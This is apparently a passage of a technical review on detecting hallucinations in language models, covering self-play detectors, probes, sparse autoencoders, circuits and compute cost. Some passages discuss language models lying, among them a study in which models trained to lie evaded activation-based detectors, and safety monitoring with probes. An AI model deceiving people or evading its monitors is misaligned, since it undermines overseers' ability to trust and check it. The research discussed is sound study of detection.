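The table gives F1 scores on RAGTruth, averaged over question answering, summarization and writing from structured data. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. All the detectors except GPT-4o use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 83.1 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| No reasoning, trained on human labels | 77.4 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
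| No reasoning, after one round of self-play | 80.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning on human labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Reasoning, after one round of self-play | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Reasoning, after three rounds of self-play | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

Self-play raised the F1 score of the detector without reasoning by 1.6 points. Out of 100 hallucinated answers, the detector would catch about 80 instead of 77, with no loss of precision. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the gain was 1.1 points. Training on human labels had already made both detectors better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model with no special training for the task.

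The reasoning detector improved more, and it gained most on texts written from structured data, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4 even though self-play used only question answering. After three rounds it roughly equalled GPT-4o, the result Yang and colleagues emphasise. But it still scored 4.6 points lower than a detector with the same base model that was simply trained on the human labels and gave no reasoning. The reasoning might still help a reviewer check the flags.

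LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 test sets from different sources, better tests whether the method works on unfamiliar data. Here the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and averaged F1 over faithful and hallucinated answers. The detector scored 82.5 before self-play, 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and FaithLens, a specialised detector trained partly on reasoning from a much larger model, scored 86.4.

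The researchers repeated the experiment with a frozen generator to test whether the generator has to keep changing. After one round the detector scored 83.3, half a point less than with an evolving generator. After the second it fell to 73.6, well below its starting point. The detector had probably adapted too closely to one source of fabrications, much as networks trained on single-step attacks learned to resist only those. The tables give no margins of error, so the half-point difference in the first round means little. The ten-point drop is less likely to be chance, but repeating the training would provide stronger evidence.

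#### "Without external supervision"

The abstract's claim that self-play can bring a small model level with advanced ones "without external supervision" is wrong if taken literally. The detector starts from human labels in RAGTruth, and the reasoning version needs them to select its training examples. The human-provided correct answers in HotpotQA then determine which fabrications count as false and which of the base model's answers count as faithful. An outside model extracts names, and the 4-billion-parameter detector learned to reason from examples written by the 7-billion-parameter model rather than from its own.

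The narrower claim that the method saves labour after the initial training is better supported. Nobody has to label new hallucinations, and neither people nor a stronger model has to write explanations. The saving is large where question sets with reliable answers already exist. Where they don't, the method has no dependable way to check its fabrications, and the ablation gives an idea of what happens. How far such synthetic labels can replace specialists is a separate question.

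### Whether invented errors resemble natural ones

A detector trained on invented errors could fail on natural ones. It might learn the style of whoever invented the errors, as dmz suspected the injury classifier had. The invented errors might also differ in kind from those a model makes on its own, or be much easier or harder to detect.

An early test by Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, produced mixed results. They deleted or replaced words in correct translations and summaries, then had the language model BART fill in the gaps without seeing the source. They labelled every word that differed from the original as hallucinated, trained a detector on these labels, and tested it on ordinary model outputs that people had annotated word by word.

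For one translation system, the detector had an F1 of 66, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 29 for the best simple alternative. Its advantage was much smaller for summaries. The crudest alternative flagged every word that did not occur in the source article. On the summariser with the fewest hallucinated words, it scored 55.1 and the trained detector scored 55.5. The detector also flagged too much, marking 49% of that summariser's words when people marked 38%. The labels may be part of the reason, because if BART replaced a word with a synonym, the synonym counted as a hallucination even though its meaning was correct.

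In the OpenAI study, inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to find, which McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation. But the natural bugs were not representative either, because the test included only those that a person had already caught. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The reason seems to be that annotators disagreed less about which critique was better when they knew where a bug was. So an unrealistic error can still be good training material if it makes the labels more reliable. The comparison between critics relies on automated judgments by GPT-4 rather than human ones, so it needs some caution.

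In Hallucination Self-Play, training on fabricated answers improved detection of hallucinations that people had marked in ordinary model outputs, which is further evidence that such training can transfer.

The errors discussed so far can be found by reading code or comparing an answer with a document. Factual errors from memory are probably a harder case. Sampling methods miss misconceptions that a model learned in training and repeats consistently. Unless someone supplies these errors from a list of known mistakes, a model told to write something false may seldom produce them, because it will tend to contradict what it learned.

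### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Improving a system on hard cases can make it worse on easy ones. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language and Foundation Models* warns that measures against hallucination, including adversarial training, often lead to overcorrection and less fluent text. On the CIFAR10 image dataset, a network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 87.3% for an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% on photographs altered by the strongest attack.

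Whether that is a good bargain depends on how many inputs come from an attacker. Suppose the ordinary network fails on every attacked photograph, and a share q of photographs are attacked. The two networks are then equally accurate when

95.2(1 − q) = 87.3(1 − q) + 45.8q

which gives a q of about 15%. Below that, ordinary training is the better choice. A detector for honest mistakes has no attacker to worry about, so practice on hard errors pays off only to the extent that it helps with natural ones.

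However, the loss seems to depend on the network and the task. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered digits only from 99.2% to 98.8%. The adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, whereas the network with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a much simpler one. Very small networks trained against strong attacks gave every picture the same label, while larger ones could fit both ordinary and altered examples. This is some reason for optimism about language models, which are far larger, but it isn't evidence about them.

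The injury classifier looks like a weak counterexample. It became harder to fool and did no worse on ordinary text, but when a classifier misses only two cases in 2,447, its miss rate could double without the test revealing it. Adversarial examples also made up only about 11% of the final training data. In a follow-up, dmz found that at an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier still judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in the validation set to be harmless. It had barely learned from the hard examples, which may be why training on them did not worsen its performance on ordinary text.

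For a detector, the loss can take the form of false alarms. Over three rounds of self-play, the reasoning detector's recall rose 9.3 points above that of the version trained by reinforcement learning on human labels, while its precision fell 2.4 points below. Most users would accept that exchange. But self-play can also reduce accuracy on familiar data. One of the 11 test sets in LLM-AggreFact is a relabelled part of RAGTruth, the dataset that the detector's first training was based on. The detector's score on that set fell from 93.5 before self-play to 88.1 after two rounds, even as its average over all 11 sets rose.

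## Interpretability and the internal signs of error

Training a detector on hard examples can make it more accurate without revealing what goes wrong inside the model that wrote the answer. Some interpretability researchers want to use that model's activations to predict whether an answer is wrong, and others want to explain why the model produced it.

Some detectors predict errors without explaining them. Haggai Maron's group at the Technion, an Israeli university, works on such detectors with researchers at NVIDIA. According to the Technion, nobody can yet fully understand how a language model operates at every level, so the group trains additional networks to find useful patterns in the model's computations, even patterns that people cannot interpret. Such a detector may work well, but users will learn little about why it flagged an answer.

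### Linear probes

A linear probe turns the activations h of one token into a probability that the answer is wrong:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical training recipe. The researchers run labelled statements through the language model, record the activations of each statement's last token at one layer, and subtract the mean. They train the probe on 70% of the statements and test it on the rest. Training takes 1,000 small steps, each of which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

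L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For an error detector, y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The language model itself doesn't change.

In the earlier example with two activations, the Mahalanobis distance was 1 for (2, 0) and 4 for (0, 2). Suppose a probe trained on labelled answers has weights of (1.5, 0) and b = −1.5. It gives (2, 0) an error probability of 82% and (0, 2) one of 18%, which reverses the ranking by distance. If the next training answer at (2, 0) is correct, its loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70. A training step of size 0.1 lowers the first weight to about 1.34 and b to about −1.58, which reduces the error probability at (2, 0) to 75%.

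Labels therefore let a probe ignore activations that are unusual but unrelated to errors. However, the probe will use any direction that separates the labels, even if it is unrelated to truth.

### SAPLMA and negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that a model needs some internal notion of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows. For example, after a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, a text is likely to call the claim a misconception.

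They also explained how a model could write a falsehood despite having such a notion. A model commits to each token before it writes the rest. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. But the opening has few true endings, and GPT-4 completed it with a false one. A true answer may also have many possible wordings, each less probable than a single false wording. Random sampling also sometimes picks an improbable token.

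*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites Snel and Oh (2025), who found that entropy could detect the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC of about 0.8 but was near chance on the tokens after it. This fits the point about commitment, since the rest of a false name may be easy to predict once the model has started it.

Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small network with three hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They trained it on 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false sentences by replacing an item's property with another item's, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They always tested SAPLMA on a topic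 left out of its training data.

With activations from layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, the best of the five layers tried, SAPLMA averaged 71% accuracy. Half the sentences were false, so guessing would score about 50%. SAPLMA classified 81% of the sentences on cities and companies correctly, but only 61% of those on animals. OPT itself scored 54% when asked directly, with five labelled examples in the prompt. A similar classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, also scored 54%. OPT's activations therefore contained information about whether a sentence was true that its answers did not show.

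*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that SAPLMA fails to generalise in very basic ways. A shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, reports results from LLaMA-30B. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* explains that negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. SAPLMA may have learned to recognise sentences that are true and contain no negation.

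A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose one direction in the activations records whether a sentence is true (t = 1 or −1) and another records whether the things it mentions belong together (m = 1 or −1). "Paris is in France" has t = 1 and m = 1, and "Paris is in Japan" has t = −1 and m = −1. The two values always agree in sentences without a negation, so a probe trained on those sentences may use the sum t + m as its score. "Paris is not in Japan" has t = 1 and m = −1, while "Paris is not in France" has t = −1 and m = 1. Both sentences score zero, so the probe cannot distinguish the true one from the false one.

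Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. But a direction that only records whether a sentence contains "not" also meets this requirement, so the method can find that one instead.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) addresses the negation problem by training a classifier on both affirmative and negated statements. The classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In more realistic scenarios, it recognised 91% of 49 clear lies, compared with 57% for ordinary logistic regression. On 18 ambiguous lies, it scored 59% and logistic regression scored 68%. Better training data can therefore overcome the negation problem, but other, untested changes to statements may have the same effect as negation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025),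 which applied probes like SAPLMA to altered versions of statements, argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

Lies also differ from ordinary hallucinations, because a model that lies presumably has the true answer available, while one that hallucinates a date may not.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

SAPLMA scores whole sentences, but a long answer can contain one false name among many correct ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes to detect invented entities, such as people, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes it.

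To create the labels, Claude 4 Sonnet identified the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported or not. If it found too little evidence either way, the researchers counted the entity as hallucinated. In a test on passages with planted errors, this process caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Some apparent mistakes by the probes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

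The training loss combines a term for tokens with a term for whole entities:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ a_i L(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ L(y_s, max p_i)

The first sum runs over all tokens. The weight a_i is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no entity. The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest token score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from tokens to entities.

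In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong. Suppose the probe gives three tokens of a hallucinated entity scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token term adds a loss of 2.30 for each low score, even if those two tokens contain no error. The entity term uses only the 0.9 and adds a loss of 0.11. The probe can therefore focus on the token that contains the error.

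The table shows recall for Llama-3.3-70B at a 10% false positive rate. The researchers trained the probes on long factual answers and trivia, so the medical and mathematical questions differed from the training data. For the last column, they also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the language model's weights.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
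| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Trivia | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The mathematics answers contain few names or dates to check, so a probe trained to recognise invented entities evidently also detected some more general sign of error in them.

LoRA improves detection on most of the sets, but it makes the result harder to interpret. When a linear probe detects errors, the information was already in the model's activations, but LoRA changes the model's computation and may have made the errors easier to detect. LoRA can also change what the model writes, which Obeso and colleagues reduced by penalizing differences from the original output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty kept the output almost unchanged, and AUROC on long answers was still 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

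The probes target invented entities and may miss false relations between real ones. For example, an answer that credits Edison with one of Tesla's inventions contains no invented name to flag.

### Networks that read every layer

The best position for a probe varies between models. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues found in *Beyond Token Probes* (2025) that, for questions about film casts, the best position in Mistral-7B was in a middle layer at the first token of the answer. Probes at the same position in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs about 0.07 lower than probes at those models' best positions.

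Their detector, ACT-ViT, avoids having to choose. It arranges the activations for an answer like a picture, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The thousands of activations at each point take the place of the red, green and blue values of a pixel. ACT-ViT then:

- shrinks the picture to 8 rows and 100 columns by keeping the largest values;
- converts the activations into a format shared by all the language models, using one linear map per model;
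- passes the result to a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images.

Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, ACT-ViT's AUROC was on average 0.028 higher than that of the best earlier method, with differences ranging from 0.006 lower to 0.07 higher. Part of the gain came from more training data, because ACT-ViT learned from all 15 sets together while each probe learned from one. When the researchers trained ACT-ViT on one set at a time, it still beat the best probe in 11 of the 15 cases. When they adapted it to a new language model by training only a new linear map, it beat the earlier methods in 13 of 15 cases.

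A detector of wrong answers can have a high AUROC just because it detects hard questions. Suppose a model answers a hard question ten times and gets nine answers wrong, then answers an easy one ten times and gets one wrong. A detector that gives every answer to the hard question the same high score, and every answer to the easy question the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 on the 20 answers. But its AUROC within either question is only 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

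*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested how much ACT-ViT relies on recognising hard questions. With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, ACT-ViT's AUROC was 0.85 over all answers and 0.79 among answers to the same question. On TyDiQA-GP, another question set, the values were 0.83 and 0.82. Recognising hard questions therefore explains little of its performance. The paper's own method was more accurate than ACT-ViT at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

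The Technion and NVIDIA group has applied the same approach to other signals. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on output probabilities, and *UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to models that process images. The group's CHARM detector, described in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), uses attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. It treats tokens as points in a graph and attention as the links between them (Ynetnews, *Can AI catch itself lying?*). On two datasets with word-level labels, CHARM was more accurate than probes that read activations. These detectors can locate a suspicious word, but they don't show how the model came to write it.

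### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation in a language model usually has no clear meaning, because it takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, introduced earlier, try to separate these concepts by approximating the activations with a few features from a dictionary:

r ≈ Σ s_i d_i

Here r is the vector of activations, d_i is the direction of feature i, and s_i measures how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the s_i are zero. During training, the autoencoder has to reconstruct r accurately while using few features.

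Suppose the activations are (2, 2), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions together can reproduce the activations, but the third can do it alone with a strength of about 2.8, so the autoencoder tends to use the third. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Javier Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active for people and things a model knows about, and others that are active for unfamiliar ones. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the corresponding directions as "I know this entity" and "I don't know this entity". A feature of the second kind could be a useful warning when a user asks about an obscure or fictional person, but it would be less useful for catching a false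 claim about someone famous.

### HalluSAE

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, April 2026) used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B to detect factual errors more generally. Each layer of the model has 3,584 activations, which the autoencoders represent using 131,072 possible features, with about 30 active at a time.

The method first selects which layers to use. At each layer, it computes the average features of correct answers, μ, and then the "energy" of every answer, E = ‖s − μ‖², which is the squared distance between the answer's features, s, and that average. The gap in energy between wrong and right answers stayed near zero up to layer 22, then grew from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35. Chen, Fan and colleagues call this a phase transition and use only the 13 layers from 23 to 35.

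Next, the method selects features that favour wrong answers over right ones. For feature i, it computes

C_i = s_i d_i·(u_wrong − u_correct)

where u_wrong and u_correct are the directions that raise the model's scores for the wrong and correct tokens. If a feature has an activity of 8 and the product of the two directions is 0.05, then C_i is 0.4. Ignoring the effect of later layers, the feature multiplies the odds of the wrong token over the correct one by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The method keeps the 100 features with the largest average effect and trains a linear probe on them. The correct token has to be known for training but not when the probe judges new answers.

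HalluSAE had an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.804 on TriviaQA. HaloScope scored 0.844 and 0.789 respectively. Some of the selected features have recognisable meanings. One was associated with giving the year as 1993, and another with confusing Tesla and Edison, or Newton and Einstein.

The evidence for a phase transition is weaker. Activations in language models are generally larger in later layers, and energy rises with the square of their size. If the activations became 4.5 times larger between layers 23 and 35 and nothing else changed, the gap would grow about 20-fold, almost exactly as observed. Choosing the layers this way also made little difference to detection. Using all 42 layers gave an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA.

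The paper's figures also call for some caution. Its main results give an accuracy of 82.8% on HaluEval, but a later table gives 85.6% for what appears to be the same detector. HalluSAE beats EigenScore, but in a version that uses attention patterns from one answer, whereas the original method compares activations from ten answers.

It is also unclear whether the sparse features caused the improvement. The baseline labelled SAPLMA is a linear probe on a single layer, while HalluSAE reads 13 layers. A fairer test would train an ordinary probe on the same 13 layers.

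*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with raw activations more directly. On answers by LLaMA-2-7B to questions about supplied documents, a detector using the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.69 for logistic regression on the raw activations. The raw activations did slightly better on summaries (0.64 against 0.62) and on texts written from structured data (0.66 against 0.64). The researchers found no consistent benefit from sparse features across models and datasets. For now, the main reason to use them is that a person may be able to interpret them.

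### The circuit for declining to answer

A list of active features still doesn't explain how they produce an answer. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. The 2025 Anthropic paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain why the model declines some questions and invents answers to others.

In this account, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name activates features for known entities, which suppress the "cannot answer" features, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppresses the default features and the model responds that it doesn't know.

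The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but has not learned the fact the user wants. For example, the model may have come across a researcher's name often enough to suppress the default of not answering, without having learned which papers that person wrote. It then answers and may credit the researcher with a well-known paper by someone else.

This explains why hallucination can be more likely for a half-familiar name than for a completely unknown one. It also suggests reducing these errors by making the decision to answer depend on whether the model can recall the requested fact. But the account doesn't apply to misconceptions learned from training data, because the model does recall an answer in those cases, but a wrong one.

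### What intervention experiments add

Researchers can test whether a feature causes errors by changing it while keeping the prompt the same. A feature can predict errors without causing them. For instance, a feature for obscure subjects might be active whenever a question is hard, and removing it would not improve the answers.

One method adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv. Another removes the part of the activations along v, h′ = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0), the second method gives (0, 1). If the model's answer changes, the part of the activations along v influences it.

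The Anthropic researchers supported their account of the refusal circuit with such an experiment. When they activated the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and claimed that he played chess. Obeso and colleagues summarise this result and Ferrando's as showing that known-entity features are causally relevant to whether a model answers or abstains, which a probe's accuracy could not have established.

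An intervention is convincing only if researchers compare it with equally large changes in random directions, because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a model. They also need to count any new errors the intervention causes. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) gives examples in which suppressing ten sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2B-IT corrected a hallucinated summary. A few examples show that correction is possible, but suppressing the features is useful only if it fixes more summaries than it spoils.

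Chen, Fan and colleagues call their selected features causal, but their main evidence is the formula for C_i, which estimates a feature's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effect through later layers. They describe interventions on these features as a promising direction for future work.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026), a follow-up that examined GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, suggests that good predictors of error may be poor tools for correcting it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* summarises the finding as showing that probes can flag a hallucination but cannot steer the model to correct it. One plausible reason is that a single direction in the model's activations can mark an answer as doubtful without containing the right one. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birth date can't recover it by becoming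 less confident in a wrong date.

### Whether the model knows that it is wrong

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper says that a model's internal state "knows" when the model is lying. Getting from an accurate probe to that conclusion takes several further claims:

- The activations separate wrong answers from right ones.
- The difference concerns truth, and not some other property that happens to accompany errors in the data.
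- The model had this information itself, before the probe's labels supplied it.
- The information is coherent enough to count as a judgment about the answer.
- The model uses it when deciding what to write.

There is good evidence that linear probes can use a model's activations to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, at least on data similar to the training set. This requires no change to the model.

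It is harder to establish whether the difference concerns truth, as the negation problem showed. RAGTruth, the dataset used in Hallucination Self-Play, presents the same difficulty. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data but in only about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that flagged all texts written from structured data, and only those, had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70. A linear probe could also identify that task perfectly from the activations, so a detector could do well on RAGTruth by recognising the task. ACT-ViT's results within questions are better evidence because the task and the question stay the same.

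*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) found that probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. HalluSAE found almost no difference between right and wrong answers before layer 23. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and methods differ, but they make it less likely that all these detectors rely on the same internal sign of error.

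The information a probe uses also probably doesn't always come from the model that made the mistake. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and tested it on text written by the other four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe on Llama can therefore flag a false name in Qwen's text using what Llama has learned, without access to what happened inside Qwen. Qwen may also have internal signs of its own error, but an accurate probe doesn't prove that it does.

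The labels used to train a probe can also add information. A model may treat as true the myth that people use only a small part of their brains. If the probe's training data contain many popular myths labelled as false, the probe could learn what they have in common and flag this one. The flag would be useful to a reader, but it would come from the labels and not from any sign of doubt in the model.

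To count as a judgment, the information must also obey some basic logic. A probe that assigns a 90% probability of truth to both "Sydney is in Australia" and "Sydney is not in Australia" has not found the model's judgment of either. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests coherence by putting an affirmed or negated premise before a statement and checking how the probe responds. It argues that a probe with incoherent results has not revealed a belief. A coherent probe could still be a poor fact checker, because a false premise in the prompt might lead it to rate a false conclusion as true.

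Evidence supports the final claim, that the model uses the information, for known-entity features but not for error probes in general. Known-entity features affect whether the model answers, so in that limited sense a model can use information about its own knowledge. But these features reflect how familiar a name is, and the model may answer wrongly without representing the answer as false.

Even when a model believes the opposite of what it writes, detectors may fail to find that belief. *Did you lie?* trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities became more accurate in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their performance dropped sharply when the model had been trained to lie. A low score from a probe therefore does not show that a model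 believes what it wrote.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Azaria and Mitchell's title. Activations often contain information about how reliable an answer is, and some of that information influences whether the model answers. Studies have not shown that a model usually knows that a particular false statement is false. A detector can flag errors accurately whether or not the model knows they are errors.

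### Acting on a flag

A specific flag is easier to act on. A doctor who sees only a score for a whole page has to check the whole page, but a highlighted drug name shows the doctor what to look up, even if nobody can explain why the probe responded to it. In the earlier example with 135 flagged answers, if checking a whole answer took five minutes and checking a single highlighted name took two, highlighting would cut the review from about 11 hours to 4.5 without changing the number of false alarms.

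An explanation of an error is most useful when different causes call for different responses. If the refusal circuit failed because a name was only half familiar, fetching a document about that person could supply the missing fact. If the model learned a falsehood from its training data, asking it again won't help, but a correct source would. If it misread a document it already had, fetching more documents may not help. No detector described here reliably distinguishes these cases.

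Interpretable features might help a reviewer decide what to check. A flag from HalluSAE's feature for confusing Tesla and Edison would suggest checking who invented something. But the feature's label comes from the few texts that activated the feature most strongly, and the feature may also respond to quite different errors. A reviewer who trusts the label too much could check the name and miss a wrong date next to it.

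Explanations can be more useful to developers than to users. A user needs to know whether to rely on one answer, while a developer who finds a faulty circuit might prevent many errors by retraining the model, and can then measure whether the error rate falls. It's therefore worth a developer spending weeks on a single mechanism, though that would be far too long for checking individual answers.

A system can also act on flags automatically. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score rose above a threshold. Without this rule, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made its remaining answers more accurate, but with a meaningful reduction in hallucinations, the model lost about half of its correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect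 both accuracy and helpfulness. A mistaken flag does less harm if it leads to a search or a human check, because the correct answer can still reach the user.

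## Computational cost

A detector may take a lot of computing to train, take a lot of computing each time it checks an answer, make users wait, or require people to spend hours interpreting its output. A method can make small demands in one of these respects and very large ones in another. Training happens once, while the detector behind a popular chatbot has to check millions of answers. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computing as generating one, but a provider can generate them in parallel in roughly the time it takes to generate one.

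### Checking each answer

Researchers usually express the computing used with a check as a multiple of the computing needed to write the answer, so 1.0 means no check. Chen and colleagues' HalluSAE paper of April 2026 compared several methods on this scale. Perplexity or token entropy required 1.1 times the computing, HalluSAE 2.3 times, and probing all 42 layers of the model 7.2 times. SelfCheckGPT required 5 times with five samples and 10 times with ten.

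The authors made this comparison themselves and don't explain how they measured it. A second table in the paper lists SelfCheckGPT with five samples at 6.5, perhaps because that figure includes the separate model that compares the samples. It also lists a SAPLMA-style probe at 1.3, HaloScope at 2.1 and semantic entropy at 10.8. The table's figure of 1.4 for EigenScore applies only to a version that uses a single answer. The original needs ten answers, so it takes about as much computation as other sampling methods.

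Checking an answer against ten samples means generating 11 answers in total, and comparing them can add a lot more computation. In SelfCheckGPT's test, the articles had about eight sentences each and the method used 20 samples, so the version with a language model as judge needed about 160 judgments per article. Semantic entropy needs two entailment checks for each pair of answers it compares. Ten answers with the same meaning require 9 pairs and 18 checks, while ten with different meanings require 45 pairs and up to 90 checks. These checks take little computation with a small model, but much more with a large one.

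HalluSAE's figure of 2.3 is harder to explain. Chen and co-authors break it down into 1.0 for the ordinary forward pass, 0.8 for the sparse autoencoders and 0.5 for the probe. The 0.8 is plausible, because computing all 131,072 features from 3,584 activations at each of 13 layers takes about 6.1 billion multiplications per token, roughly two thirds of what the 9-billion-parameter model needs. But a linear probe on 100 features needs only 100 multiplications, so arithmetic can't account for the 0.5, which may reflect slow software.

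Most of the 0.8 also looks avoidable. HalluSAE uses public autoencoders described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). They compute each feature separately, by multiplying the activations by that feature's weights and setting the result to zero if it falls below a threshold. So once developers have chosen 100 features, they can skip the rest. That leaves about 360,000 multiplications per token, or 0.004% of those the model itself performs, so HalluSAE could probably need little more computation than an ordinary probe.

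For the same reason, the figure of 7.2 for "full-layer probing" presumably refers to a detector that runs autoencoders at all 42 layers. A linear probe that reads every activation in those layers needs about 150,000 multiplications per token. Even the Mahalanobis distance, which uses a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, needs about 13 million per token for one layer, or 0.14% of the model's computation.

Independent measurements support the low estimates for probes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) timed the copying of one layer's activations out of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With one request at a time, copying added no measurable delay to a forward pass of about 26 milliseconds. With eight at a time, it added 0.067%. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory. These figures leave out the probe itself, but a linear probe adds only one multiplication per activation.

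*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured complete systems, comparing probes with the common practice of running a separate guard model before the main model answers. The system with the slowest probe was more than twice as fast as the one with the smallest guard model (780 million parameters). The systems with probes used 6.5 to 7.0 GB of memory, compared with 8.0 to 22.8 GB for those with guard models. Both papers studied safety monitoring, not factual errors, but a probe does the same amount of arithmetic whatever it has learned to predict.

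### Delay for the user

If a provider has spare hardware, it can generate the ten samples alongside the original answer. They all finish at about the same time, so the user's only extra wait is for the comparison. The objection that sampling is too slow for chatbots is therefore mainly about computing capacity, since delay becomes a problem when the hardware is busy and the samples have to queue.

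A detector that needs the whole answer can also cause delay. Chatbots usually display text as the model writes it. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds, but the user can start reading almost immediately. With semantic entropy or a separate fact-checking model, the chatbot must either hold the text back for six seconds plus the time the check takes, or display it and add a warning later. The token-level probes of Obeso and colleagues avoid this choice because they score each token as it appears.

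OpenAI has a model called Safety Reasoner that reasons about whether content is safe. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what this model should assess, and sometimes runs it in the background to keep delays short. Running a check in the background can mean that its warning arrives late, which may be good enough for someone reading an essay, but not for a program that has already acted on the answer.

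### Training the detector

Adversarial training in its original form multiplies the computation needed for training. In ordinary training, the network runs forward on a batch of examples to compute the loss, then backward to find how each parameter should change. Min-max training also needs a forward and backward pass for each step of the attack, to find how each pixel should change. With K attack steps before every update, each update therefore takes K + 1 passes. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR10, so each update took eight passes instead of one.

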